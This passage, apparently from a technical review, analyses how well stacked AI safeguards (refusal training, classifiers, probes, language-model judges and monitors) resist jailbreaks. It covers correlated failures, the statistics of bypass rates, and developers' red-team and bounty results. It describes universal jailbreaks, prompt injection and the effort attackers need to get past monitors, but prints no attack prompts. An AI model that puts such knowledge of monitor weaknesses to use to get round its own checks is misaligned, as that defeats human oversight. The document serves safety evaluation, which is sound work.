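| Vicuna, six layers without the guard | 57.3% | 47.3% | 64.7% |
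| Vicuna, both text filters | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Vicuna, both probes | 75% | 67% | 73% |
| Vicuna, middle-layer probe and priming prompt | 76% | 67% | 73% |
| Vicuna, unusual-character filter and aggregator | 66% | 59% | 65% |
| Vicuna, all seven layers | 2.3% | 1.7% | 3.0% |
| Llama 2, six layers without the guard | 6.3% | 1.3% | 5.3% |
| Llama 2, all seven layers | 0% | 0.3% | 1.3% |

The composed estimate for the six-layer stack on Vicuna was ten percentage points too low. By that estimate, adding five layers to the best single layer would have cut its 64.7% bypass rate by about 17 points, but they cut it by only 7. None of the four pairs of layers outperformed the better layer in the pair. On Llama 2, the six-layer stack had a bypass rate almost five times the composed estimate and slightly higher than that of the priming prompt alone, though that second difference is too small to mean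 much.

These gaps are unlikely to be chance. The whole-stack rate was above the composed estimate in all three repetitions of the five Vicuna comparisons without the guard. On Llama 2, the search got past the six assembled layers but failed against at least one of them separately in 17 of the 300 results. In 2 results, it got past every layer separately but not the assembled stack. The consistent direction of the gaps matters more than the published p-values, between 0.0005 and 0.04, which are probably somewhat too small because the significance tests treat the 300 results as independent although they come from only 100 requests.

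The comparison for all seven layers is inconclusive. On Vicuna, the rates of 2.3% and 1.7% correspond to 7 and 5 results out of 300. If those were the true rates, a tester using separate sets of requests would need about 7,000 requests in each set to tell them apart reliably. On Llama 2, no attack got past the seven layers. The upper confidence bound on the attack success rate would be 1% if the 300 results were independent, and 3% if the three searches on each request always had the same outcome.

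Multiplying the six separate attack success rates on Vicuna, which range from 65% to 75%, gives 14%, about a quarter of the measured 57.3%. But this product counts the model's own refusals six times, because each rate comes from attacks on one safeguard with the model behind it. To count the refusals once, one can divide each rate by 74%, the attack's success rate against the model with no safeguard, then multiply the six quotients together and multiply the result by 74%. This gives 64%, which is too high. Combining the same measurements another way gives 47%, so the estimate depends on the method used.

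### How much of the gap is luck in the search

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to layers that interact once assembled, which separate measurements can't reveal. Their own control run suggests a simpler explanation for much of it. Two searches against the unprotected model each succeeded on about 74% of requests, with a correlation of 0.62. By the correlation formula, both succeeded on

0.74 × 0.74 + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.667

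or about 67% of requests. So for two layers that do nothing whatsoever, the composed estimate would be 67% when the true rate is 74%. That gap of seven points is about the size of the gaps for the four pairs, which ran from 6.7 to 8.7 points. One of those pairs consists of the two text filters, which blocked almost none of these prompts and so had little opportunity to interact.

Adding layers makes this worse, because the composed estimate excludes a request if any one of the searches fails by chance or if the grader misses any one of the harmful answers. If success probabilities vary across requests according to a beta distribution with the same average and correlation, six searches against the unprotected model would all succeed on only about 56% of requests.

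This weakens the evidence that assembling the layers made them less effective against attacks. The composed estimate is still an unreliable forecast, because it tends to underestimate attack success whenever searches are partly random. It counts a request only if every separate search succeeded, whereas an attacker needs just one successful search against the assembled stack.

### Harmless requests that the assembled stack refused

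The evidence that layers interact is much better for false refusals, because those tests used a fixed set of harmless prompts and involved no search. Alotaibi and Ahmed sent 100 harmless requests, written as counterparts to the harmful ones, through each of the seven safeguards separately and then through the whole stack. They counted a false refusal whenever a filter blocked the prompt or the model declined to answer.

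When each safeguard was tested alone, the false refusal rate ranged from 8%, the same as the unprotected model's, to 39% with the priming prompt. Of the 100 prompts, 60 were refused by at least one safeguard, so the composed estimate is 60%. The full stack refused 83 prompts, which were those 60 plus 23 that had been answered in every separate test.

The extra refusals arise because two layers change what happens after a prompt is admitted. The priming prompt makes the model more inclined to decline, and the aggregator then sends this more cautious model four garbled copies of the request. The model may refuse a harmless question that it would answer with only one of these layers in place. The probes also read activations produced by the altered input.

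Alotaibi and Ahmed calculate that independent refusals would have produced a rate of 81%, close to the measured 83%. But their calculation counts the model's own 8% seven times, just as the product of bypass rates repeatedly counted the model's own refusals. Counting it once gives about 68%, so the measured rate is well above what independence predicts, and even further above the 60% from the separate tests.

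The same stack refused 398 of 400 harmless prompts (99.5%) from OR-Bench, a public collection of safe requests that models tend to mistake for dangerous ones. The composed estimate for these prompts was 90%. No comparison was possible on Llama 2, because even without safeguards the model refused half of the 100 harmless counterparts, and at least one layer refused every remaining prompt.

Interactions that make a model refuse harmless questions should, if anything, also make it refuse harmful ones. This is another reason to suspect that much of the gap in the bypass rates comes from luck in the searches rather than from weakened layers.

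### Gates that judge the same actions

Yang's experiment avoids both complications. Every gate judged the same 560 harmful actions, so the results did not depend on luck in an attacker's search. The gates read the text of an action and return a verdict without altering the text, so running them in sequence should not change their verdicts. The whole-stack miss rate for these gates is therefore the share of actions that all of them miss, which Yang could calculate by comparing verdicts. However, the experiment had no attacker looking for actions that would get past every gate.

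The stack had one layer of fixed text patterns and four language-model judges, three from Anthropic and one recorded as GPT-5.5. The 560 actions came from three collections: 129 actions that the developers had used to tune the patterns, another 344 actions, and 87 actions involving cloud systems, which the patterns were not written for. The patterns missed about 6% of each of the first two collections and 53% of the cloud actions.

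Multiplying miss rates gave a nearly correct estimate for the patterns and one judge (1.4% predicted, 1.3% observed), but the estimate for two judges was almost five times too low. The error grows quickly with more judges. The three Anthropic judges all missed the same 26 actions, while multiplying their miss rates predicts only one action missed by all three.

Yang expresses such results as a number of multiplication-equivalent layers. If n independent layers each miss a share g of the actions, they all miss the same action with probability g^n. Setting this equal to the observed joint miss rate and solving for n gives

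n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

When the layers have different miss rates, g is their geometric mean. Two of the judges each missed 59 of the 560 actions, or 10.5%, and both missed 29, or 5.2%, so

n = ln(0.0518) / ln(0.1054) = −2.96 / −2.25 = 1.32

Together, the two judges are about as effective as one and a third independent layers. For the patterns with one of these judges, n is 2.06, slightly better than two independent layers. If two layers with equal miss rates missed exactly the same actions, n would be 1. With unequal rates, the minimum is a little higher (1.06 for the patterns and this judge) because the more accurate layer still stops everything it stopped alone.

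Values ranged from 1.21 to 1.57 for the six pairs of judges and from 1.80 to 2.13 for the four pairings of patterns with a judge. Using judges from different companies made little difference. A DeepSeek judge, which Yang ran on two of the three collections, had values of 1.31 to 1.43 when paired with the other judges.

Improving one layer may also fail to improve the stack. Yang added patterns for cloud systems, which cut the pattern layer's miss rate from 13.4% to 10.0%. Any composed estimate of the miss rate that includes this layer would fall by about a quarter. But every group of three judges already caught all the actions that the new patterns caught, so adding the patterns to such a group stopped no more actions.

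The near-independence of patterns and judges only partly held on other material. Every layer missed more than half of 558 risky command-line snippets from another research team, and the pairings of patterns with judges fell about midway between independence and complete overlap. Most of that overlap was associated with the snippets' difficulty.

### Finding no dependence is not showing independence

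None of the four pairings of patterns with a judge showed a statistically significant association. This doesn't establish independence, because too few actions may have got past both layers to reveal an association. Yang therefore also ran an equivalence test, which supports near-independence only if the data rule out any dependence larger than a limit fixed in advance. An ordinary test instead presumes independence unless the data contradict it.

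The limit was stated as an odds ratio, which compares the odds that one layer misses an action when the other layer missed it with the odds when the other caught it. Under independence the ratio is 1. One judge missed 7 of the 75 actions that the patterns had missed, and 52 of the 485 that they had caught:

odds ratio = (7 / 68) / (52 / 433) = 0.86

A pair passed only if its whole 90% confidence interval lay between 0.5 and 2. For this pair, the interval ran from 0.37 to 1.79. For the patterns and the GPT-5.5 judge, which had only two joint misses, it ran from 0.31 to 10. None of the four pairs passed, and three had intervals so wide that they would have failed even with an observed ratio of exactly 1.

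Developers could reasonably object that only the upper limit matters to them, because a ratio below 0.5 means that the layers tend to catch what the others miss and the composed estimate is too cautious. Only two of the four pairs stay below 2. Yang did not specify a one-sided test in advance, so this is only suggestive evidence about two pairs.

Yang had also set a second limit, a correlation below 0.30, and all four pairings met it. However, two judges whose misses clearly overlap also met it. The GPT-5.5 judge missed 8 actions and the other judge missed 95. They missed 5 of the same actions, but multiplying their miss rates predicts only 1.4 shared misses. Their correlation was only 0.15 because two layers with such unequal miss rates cannot be highly correlated. Under the original plan, a limit that such a pair could meet would prove nothing, so Yang discarded it and concluded that independence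 had not been established.

The sample is too small to test the predicted joint miss rate of 1.4% precisely. Seven joint misses in 560 actions are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.5% to 2.6%, or about a third of the prediction to nearly twice it.

None of the 129 actions in the collection got past both the patterns and any judge, but the 95% upper confidence bound on the joint miss rate is still 1 − 0.05^(1/129), or 2.3%. The patterns missed 6.2% of these actions. If a judge missed 10.5% of them, the composed estimate would be 0.65%, and if the two layers missed independently, there would be no joint miss in 129 actions 43% of the time. That would also happen about 7% of the time if the true joint rate were 2%, about three times the estimate. Showing with 95% confidence that the joint rate is no higher than 0.65% would take about 460 actions with no joint miss.

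### Referring an action to a human

The gates could also return "review", which passes the action to a person. The GPT-5.5 judge did this for 47 of the 560 harmful actions, and the other judges did so for between 2 and 17. The GPT-5.5 judge's miss rate is by far the lowest if a referral counts as a catch, but ordinary if it counts as a miss because nobody may be there to review the action. Yang calculated everything both ways and found that five conclusions depended on the choice.

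| Result | Referral counts as a catch | Referral counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 judge's own miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| Its correlation with the other judges | 0.15 to 0.25 | at least 0.33 |
| Comparisons in which patterns plus a judge significantly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Actions it stops that three other judges all missed | 21 | 13 |
| Multiplication-equivalent layers when paired with another judge | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |

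In every row, counting referrals as catches favours the judge that refers most often. This can mislead someone choosing layers, as the last row shows. The three Anthropic judges scored between 1.21 and 1.32 when paired with each other, so a judge from another company seems to add some independence. But about half of that advantage disappears when its referrals are not counted as catches.

Counting a referral as a catch is reasonable when a reviewer reads each one and judges it well, but not when the stack has no reviewer or an overloaded one. The main contrast holds whether referrals count as catches or misses. Pairings of patterns with judges have values from 1.86 to 2.09 when referrals count as misses, compared with 1.22 to 1.44 for pairs of judges.

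### Further evidence from other studies

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, measured what share of successful jailbreaks various guards removed, both individually and in combination. They did not multiply the individual results to estimate the combined ones, but their figures allow the comparison. For example, Meta's Prompt Guard 2 removed 54.0% of successful jailbreaks, leaving 46.0%, and another guard model, WildGuard, left 20.1%. Multiplying the two remaining shares gives an estimate of 9.2% for the pair, but together the guards left 13.3%.

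| Guards | Product of the separate figures | Measured for the combination |
|---|---|---|
| Input: Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard | 9.2% | 13.3% |
| Input: filter for improbable text and Prompt Guard 2 | 37.2% | 30.4% |
| Output: Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard | 9.6% | 16.3% |
| Output: those two and GuardReasoner | 3.2% | 13.3% |
| Output: those three and XGuard | 2.7% | 12.4% |
| Two input guards, then two output guards | 2.9% | 5.4% |

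The four output guards are all language models that look for harmful content, and together they left more than four times as many successful attacks as the product predicts. Going from two of them to four cut the measured figure by a quarter and the product by almost three quarters. The filter for improbable text with Prompt Guard 2 did better than the product, probably because they stop different kinds of attack. (The last row multiplies the measured result for a pair of input guards by the measured result for a pair of output guards, so it tests only whether the two stages fail independently.)

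These figures are averages over five attacks and two older models, and a request counts as broken if any of up to 80 attempts succeeds. Averaging over attacks of varying difficulty can by itself make the product too low, so the gaps reflect both differences between attacks and overlap on individual prompts. Luo and Han chose the attacks because they succeeded against unprotected models, and did not adapt them to the guards.

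Multiplying per-layer estimates sometimes works for a filter and the model behind it. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) examines detectors of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model will read. Attacks that two production detectors missed succeeded against the model 39% to 44% of the time, and attacks that the detectors caught would have succeeded 37% to 46% of the time. The model's failure rate was thus about the same for missed and caught attacks, as independence requires. The confidence intervals overlap, so this experiment also did not detect dependence, but it does not rule dependence out. The paper presents the result as bad news, since the detectors were no better at stopping attacks that would succeed against the model than attacks that would have failed anyway.

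The overlap among language-model judges also appears outside safety work. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven companies to decide how pairs of sentences are logically related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, whereas multiplying their error rates of around 30% predicts 0.04 items. Using the effective sample size formula for clustered tests, Kohli estimates that the panel is worth about 2.2 independent votes. Yang's formula would give 2.6 layers for the same data. People also disagreed about many of these items, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

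The information that safeguard layers read can matter more than which model they use. In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, Zanolini (2026) found that small models checking payments approved the same frauds when they relied on the same forged record. Belonging to the same model family did not predict these joint failures.

### From stacks that often fail to stacks that rarely do

All the measurements above come from safeguards that fail often, because the comparison needs enough failures to measure. Luo and Han tried the strongest commercial models in pilot runs, but so few attacks succeeded that a guard could barely lower the success rate. Alotaibi and Ahmed had the same problem with the guard model on Llama 2, which let through about 1% of attacks. When they compared its results across repeated runs, two of the three correlations were about zero and the other was 0.70, so they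 could not tell whether even the guard's own failures were repeatable.

A high failure rate also limits how far a composed estimate can be too low. When the estimate is 47.3%, the true rate can't be more than about twice as high, because no rate exceeds 100%. For the same six kinds of layer on Llama 2, the composed estimate was 1.3%, and the measured rate was almost five times that. An estimate of one in a million could be too low by a factor of a thousand or more. But two models are far too few to establish how the error grows as failures become rarer, so a developer can't use the factor of 1.2 from Vicuna, or of 5 from Llama 2, to correct the estimate for a better stack.

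Carrying over the correlation instead of the ratio is not much safer. The median correlation between Yang's judges was 0.23 in one collection of actions and 0.53 in another. If two layers each missed 0.1% of attempts, correlations of that size would make the product of their miss rates hundreds of times too low, but nobody has measured whether such correlations persist at such low miss rates. The attempts that get past a very good layer may be unlike those that get past a mediocre one, and the misses of two very good layers could overlap almost completely or hardly at all.

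Some findings from weak stacks also apply to strong ones because they concern how layers work and do not depend on the rates. In any stack, a layer that rewrites prompts changes what later layers receive, and adding a detector that catches only what others already catch does not help. The studies also provide counterexamples to common arguments for multiplying. Choosing judges from different companies did not make their failures independent, and improving a layer's own score did not always improve the stack.

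Alotaibi and Ahmed advise treating a composed estimate as a best case, which fits all of their comparisons with enough failures to be informative. But the results don't establish that such estimates are always too low. Alotaibi and Ahmed's own reasoning allows an error in either direction, and the filter for improbable text with Prompt Guard 2 left fewer successful attacks than the product predicted. They leave open how to measure dependence between safeguards that almost never fail.

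## What developers' published safeguard tests measure

AI developers usually release a model with a system card, a report on how they tested it. The cards contain many precise percentages, but most of these are per-layer rates. For the whole stack, developers tend to report the number of successful attacks but not the number of attempts, so readers can't calculate a bypass rate.

### Rates for refusal training alone

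The main jailbreak figures in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card, from September 2026, cover refusal training alone. Attacker models wrote a fixed set of prompts, and OpenAI measured how many of them Astra refused.

| Kind of request | GPT-5.6 Sol refused | GPT-6 Astra refused | 95% interval for Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 95.6% to 98.7% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 96.8% to 99.5% |
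| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 96.9% to 99.5% |
| Cyberattacks | 59.0% | 91.5% | 88.4% to 94.4% |

Each of these intervals supports claims about one layer on one set of prompts. For cyberattacks, refusal training let through between 5.6% and 11.6% of prompts. The intervals' widths suggest a few hundred prompts per category, so even for a layer that let nothing through, the upper bound on the rate let through would be not far below 1%.

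The comparison with the older model probably exaggerates the improvement, because the attackers wrote their prompts to beat earlier GPT models. Prompts written to beat Astra would presumably succeed more often. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker model that had supplied no training data, so the high scores don't come only from training on the same attacker. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* repeats the 91.5% soon after listing the other layers of the stack, and a hurried reader could mistake the remaining 8.5% for the share of attacks that get through the whole stack.

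Other developers publish similar measures. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes testing the underlying model with single-turn jailbreak templates and counting how often a template gets an answer to a request that the model would otherwise have refused. This conditional rate leaves out harmful requests that the model answers without a jailbreak. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports its automated safety test results as changes from an earlier model. An improvement of two percentage points could be a fall from 3% to 1% or from 40% to 38%, so the change alone doesn't put a bound on the rate.

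### Multiplying the ChatGPT agent figures

OpenAI's card for ChatGPT agent, from July 2025, gives a rate for each layer that could stop a biology answer, so a reader can compose an estimate. The model responded safely to 87.9% of a set of prompts written by red-teamers, people who attack a system on the developer's behalf. Combined with the earlier cascade figures for the monitor, 96.0% for its topic classifier and 83.8% for its reasoning model, this gives:

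0.121 × (1 − 0.960 × 0.838) = 0.121 × 0.196 = 0.024

Multiplying the three per-layer figures gives an estimate of 2.4%. The figures come from three different test sets, so this estimate isn't a bypass rate for any population of attempts.

The 12.1% comes from prompts written by experienced red-teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety, who were trying to get dangerous details out of the model. OpenAI also tested the model on difficult prompts resembling real traffic, and it failed 3.1% of the time. Using that figure cuts the composed estimate to 0.6%.

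The 96.0% comes from a sample designed to resemble ordinary traffic, where the classifier had to separate biology from everything else. Most biology in ordinary traffic is undisguised, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the classifier catches attackers who hide the topic. OpenAI also set the classifier's threshold to catch at least 95% of the biology in this kind of traffic, so the score partly reflects that setting.

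The reasoning model's 83.8% comes from a deliberately hard set containing jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed and borderline cases that biologists had labelled by hand. The model would probably do better on typical dangerous answers, so this figure may understate its performance. The classifier's figure may overstate its performance, and the card doesn't show which error is larger.

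The chain rule multiplies the 12.1% by the monitor's miss rate on the answers that the model gave but should have refused to give. If the topic classifier caught only 60% of those answers, perhaps because the same disguise worked on both layers, the whole-stack rate would be 6.0%. If it caught 96% and the reasoning model caught 99% of what it saw, the rate would be 0.6%. OpenAI describes the 12.1% as the cases in which the other safeguards are needed, and running the monitor on those cases would have measured the miss rate.

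For the newer Astra, OpenAI tested the two parts of the monitor together and reported one result for the pair, so readers no longer have to guess how they combine. The test still leaves out the model's refusals. OpenAI writes that it trains those refusals separately from the classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards". Separate training may well help, but it is not evidence that the layers fail independently, as the experiments on separately written programs showed. Counting the prompts that beat both layers would provide evidence on whether they do.

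### Successful attacks without a count of attempts

The ChatGPT agent card also has end-to-end results. Sixteen red-teamers attacked an early version of the product with its safeguards in place. They sent OpenAI their conversations whenever they thought they had obtained something unsafe, which happened 110 times. They also made 69 submissions that they considered safe but worth a look, including 25 complaints that the model had refused too much. Of the 179 submissions, 16 came with scores above OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk.

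The 16 successes are 8.9% of the 179 submissions, but the success rate per attempt could be much lower, because red-teamers don't usually submit failed attempts and a single submission could contain several conversations. If each submission represented ten attempts, the rate would be about 0.9%, and if each represented 100, about 0.09%. The 16 may also not all have been bypasses. OpenAI patched some and decided on review that others were allowed content, but didn't say how many fell into each group.

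Over four rounds of attack and repair, UK AISI's testers found seven universal attacks, which work across many harmful requests without being redesigned for each. The testing began on an older model with an earlier set of safeguards, and all seven attacks later worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent too. The testers could read the monitor's reasoning and OpenAI's internal policies, which ordinary users can't. OpenAI patched all seven and planned to give UK AISI the updated system for further testing. The attacks show that the early stack had a bypass rate above zero against well-informed experts. New tests are needed to put an upper bound on the patched stack's rate.

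FAR.AI, a research organisation, spent 40 hours on the same product and found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which beat some layers but not all. A test that scored only the final result would miss findings like these. FAR.AI also warned that the stack relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, which could make the monitor a single point of failure.

OpenAI tested account review separately. It ran two days of red-team traffic through its enforcement process. The process queued every active red-teamer for human review, and staff banned them all. If all 16 experts were active, and the process treats each person independently, the upper bound on its miss rate is still 17%. People hired to attack a system for hours are also easier to spot than someone who asks a few careful questions.

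More than a year later, OpenAI's tests of the assembled Astra stack were much larger, but they don't yield a rate either. In one part of the automated testing, the model under attack used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours (measured on an older chip, the A100), not counting the attackers' computing time. Old jailbreaks and systematic variations of them produced no working exploits on a benchmark of hacking tasks. Searches for new methods did find jailbreaks that obtained help with exploit development, and OpenAI responded with further mitigations. GPU-hours measure effort, but they can't be used to calculate a bound on the rate without the number of attempts.

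Four private red-teaming companies also attacked Astra, with feedback on which stage of the stack had blocked them, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. If each company's work counts as one campaign, zero successes in four gives an upper bound of 53% on the success rate. The bound is high despite so much expert work because four is a very small sample of attackers. OpenAI's own search had found working jailbreaks, so the companies' failure to find any can't mean there were none.

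### A campaign that counted its attempts

Cunningham and colleagues did publish the number of attempts. The campaign described earlier found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, so the upper bound on the rate is about 4.74/198,000, or 2.4 in 100,000. They ran similar campaigns against three earlier designs.

| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Found per 100,000 attempts | 95% upper bound per 100,000 |
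|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| One classifier that reads prompt and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 2.4 |

The paper presents the production system as the most robust of the four, and it has the lowest observed rate. But the upper bound on its rate is higher than the cascade's, because it received only about a third as many attempts. Even its lower rate than the oldest design's could be due to chance. If the two were equally vulnerable, the production system would account for at most one of their 14 combined vulnerabilities about 15% of the time. Anthropic also changed the campaign before testing the last two designs, replacing four of the eight target questions, giving participants sample questions with the grading criteria, and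 raising the top reward to $35,000.

The 2.4 in 100,000 isn't an upper bound on the whole-stack bypass rate as defined here, because it counts attempts in queries but successes in high-risk vulnerabilities. A high-risk vulnerability is a method that gets answers to at least six of the eight target questions. If each answer took its own query, the one vulnerability involved at least six successful queries. Six in 198,000 is about 3 in 100,000, which already exceeds 2.4. Methods that got five or fewer answers aren't counted, so the share of queries that drew a harmful answer could be much higher.

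Anthropic counted as attempts only queries from users whom the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time, to exclude people who had joined for free access to the model. This is sensible because ordinary queries would inflate n and make the stack look safer. It would also exclude anyone whose attacks rarely triggered the classifiers, though there may have been no such people.

A bigger difficulty is that the attempts were not independent, since one person may send hundreds of variations on an idea. If 50 people made the attempts (the real number may be quite different), one of them succeeded, and each person counts as one trial, the upper bound is 9.1%. Up to about one in eleven comparable people might then find a vulnerability with similar effort. This bound is almost 4,000 times the one that counts each attempt as a trial, although both use the same single success.

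Future attackers also needn't resemble bounty hunters, and the testing of the cascade gives direct evidence of this. In 569,000 attempts, no participant found a method that got the system to answer all eight questions in detail comparable to an unguarded model's. Treated as a zero-failure test, this gives an upper bound of about 0.5 in 100,000, but the bound applies only to the people who had joined the programme. Experts working outside it, with substantial effort and automated tools, did find universal jailbreaks for the same system.

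Participants spent 1,736 hours in total, most of it without success, but the one successful attack on the production system took 30 hours to develop. That is less than a working week, and an attacker who finds such a method can keep using it until Anthropic discovers and blocks it.

The paper also reports results for individual safeguard layers. On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak exchanges, a probe that read activations from every layer of the model let through about 1.4% of attacks. That is nearly 3,000 times the production system's rate of vulnerabilities per attempt, probably mainly because the probe's figure counts single exchanges and the production figure counts methods. The detectors can be compared fairly with each other because they all judged the same exchanges. The probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each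 other, and pairing the probe with a classifier stopped the most attacks. This fits Yang's finding that adding a layer that works differently helps more than adding another of the same kind, though a correlation between scores isn't the same as a correlation between failures.

During development and red-teaming, Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding software could act as jailbreaks even when the classifiers themselves worked. Per-layer tests of the classifiers would miss these bugs, so the researchers recommend end-to-end testing.

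### Success as a function of the attacker's budget

OpenAI reports Astra's results against attackers who adapt over a conversation as a curve over the number of attempts. The model succeeds at n attempts only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n. If attempts were independent and equally likely to work, the curve would keep falling towards zero, so a curve that flattens out would suggest that attackers can easily get unsafe help with some requests but not with the rest. This makes the curve more informative than a single rate, but OpenAI tested the model without its production safeguards, so the curve measures only refusal training.

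Gray Swan, a company that specialises in prompt injection attacks, tested a version of Astra with safeguards switched on, using attacks from a curated set of 1,810. The estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, averaged over scenarios, was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

That 8.5% could reflect very different single-attempt success rates. If every scenario were equally hard and attempts were independent, each attempt would succeed 0.59% of the time, since 1 − 0.9941^15 is 8.5%. At the other extreme, attacks might always succeed in 8.5% of scenarios and never in the rest, which would make the single-attempt rate 8.5%. The forecast success rate within 100 attempts is 45% in the first case and still 8.5% in the second. Gray Swan also estimated success within 1 and 10 attempts, which helps distinguish such cases. The attacks came from a fixed collection, so none of these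 figures covers an attacker who adapts to Astra.

### What developers count as a bypass

The Astra card gives one absolute rate for a safeguarded configuration on harmful biology requests. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, sent the system requests that it thought a model should refuse. The system refused 82.9% of them, so 17.1% got through. It allowed 95.3% of harmless requests. In OpenAI's own test, the model without its monitors gave unsafe answers to only 0.2% of severe requests and 3.0% of dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and dangerous uses.

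A stack shouldn't let through more than its best layer does, so the two tests must differ in their requests or in their definition of a harmful answer. SecureBio decided for itself what a model should and shouldn't answer, and it noted in an earlier assessment that the answers that get through vary in risk. Multiplying OpenAI's 0.2% by a monitor's miss rate would estimate something quite different from what SecureBio measured.

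A single rate also can't describe the stack for every user, because OpenAI gives accounts it considers high-risk a model that refuses more, and approved researchers one that refuses less. Anyone reporting a whole-stack rate needs to state which configuration it covers.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model released in two forms. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser ones for approved users. Anthropic ran its standard tests of harmful requests on Mythos, so they mostly measure the model's own behaviour. For Fable, Anthropic reports in the summary that it found no evidence of a jailbreak of "critical severity". Without a number of attempts, this finding can't bound how often such jailbreaks succeed, and it doesn't exclude less severe ones.

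SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that a public bounty for the previous version, Fable 5, drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. It produced no universal jailbreak and two that worked only for particular, simpler tasks. If the attempts were independent, the upper bounds on the success rate per attempt would be 3 in 100,000 for universal jailbreaks and 6.3 in 100,000 for the narrower ones. A private bounty received 2,000 submissions and yielded no jailbreaks. Another company spent 20 hours trying to create ransomware and failed, but it attacked an older model, Opus 4.8, with Fable's safeguards added, so it tested those added layers rather than the stack that Anthropic released.

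Soon after Fable 5's launch, a hacker announced a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic said it wasn't a real one. Whether it counts as a bypass depends on how the term is defined. Anthropic intended Fable 5 to block hacking and penetration testing in general, including legitimate work by security professionals, because it couldn't yet limit access to people it knew to be trustworthy. A tester who gets help with a routine security check has therefore bypassed the safeguards, but may not have obtained anything dangerous.

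Blocked attempts are also harder to score with Fable 5. According to Anthropic, when its classifiers detect a cyber request, the older Opus 4.8 responds instead. An attacker may still get an answer, though from a weaker model, so testers have to decide in advance whether a harmful answer from Opus 4.8 counts as a bypass.

One way to avoid these disputes is to measure what people can do with the system. In the ChatGPT agent tests, OpenAI gave people without a biology background two quizzes on making biological weapons, one with the guarded product and one with only ordinary resources such as search engines. On one topic, the average score was 50.5% with the product and 44.7% without it. On the other, it was 36.9% with the product and 37.8% without it. OpenAI had designed the study to detect a large effect of 0.6 standard deviations, and the differences were smaller than that. With between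 33 and 48 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a small or moderate benefit.

### From red-teamers' hours to a risk estimate

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, use the time it takes to get past the safeguards instead of the bypass rate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Their example is for a hypothetical developer whose model could help novices cause large-scale harm, and it relies mainly on an end-to-end test.

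Experts first write a set of requests that represent the steps towards the harm. Red-teamers then try to get the guarded system to answer all of them, in any order and by any method. Graders score each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as an unguarded model would give. Each red-teamer's results form a curve of requests answered against hours spent on evasion. Unlike a bypass rate, the curve shows how the time needed per request changes. If a red-teamer finds a universal jailbreak after 30 hours, the curve rises steeply from then on, because further requests take almost no extra time.

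The developer measures account bans separately, since constantly banning red-teamers would interrupt the main test. When a red-teamer does something that would have led to a ban, the developer tells them and adds time to their total. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account. If that takes ten hours and a red-teamer would have lost three accounts, their total rises by 30 hours. This part of the estimate therefore combines separate measurements, but by adding hours instead of multiplying failure rates.

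The next step converts time into risk. Let Q be the number of requests a novice makes per day with an unguarded model, and E(r) the total time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests. Somebody who has made r requests has the same chance of success with or without safeguards, but reaches that point later:

chance of success with safeguards after r/Q + E(r) days = chance without safeguards after r/Q days

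Experts also estimate how many people a year attempt the harm, how much damage a success would do and how long people are willing to keep trying. The annual risk is the number of attempts, times the damage per success, times the average chance of success over the time people will invest. The developer subtracts the risk that would exist without the AI, and the difference is what the guarded model adds. (The printed formula for the risk without the AI uses the success curve of the unguarded model, which must be a slip.)

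Suppose 100 people a year make an attempt, and each has a 5% chance of success if they persist to the end. Each needs to make 300 requests. At ten a day, this takes 30 days with the unguarded model, and evading the safeguards for all 300 adds another 60 days.

| Situation | Days needed | Share who persist that long | Successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 180 | 2% | 0.1 |
| Unguarded model | 30 | 40% | 2.0 |
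| Guarded model | 90 | 10% | 0.5 |

In this invented example, the unguarded model adds 1.9 successes a year and the guarded one adds 0.4. If a universal jailbreak cut the time needed to evade the safeguards from 60 days to four, an attempt would take 34 days and most of the protection would disappear. The result depends on the most efficient attack available, which an average bypass rate hardly reflects.

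Clymer and colleagues therefore assume that somebody may find such an attack after release. The developer keeps red-teamers working throughout deployment, pays for reports of jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks on black markets once a novice could afford them. In one simulation, a universal jailbreak appeared suddenly, and the estimated risk took three months to exceed the acceptable level because attempts to cause the harm take time. A developer who can repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month would be fast enough. The three-month figure comes from example settings, and a real developer would have to justify its own settings.

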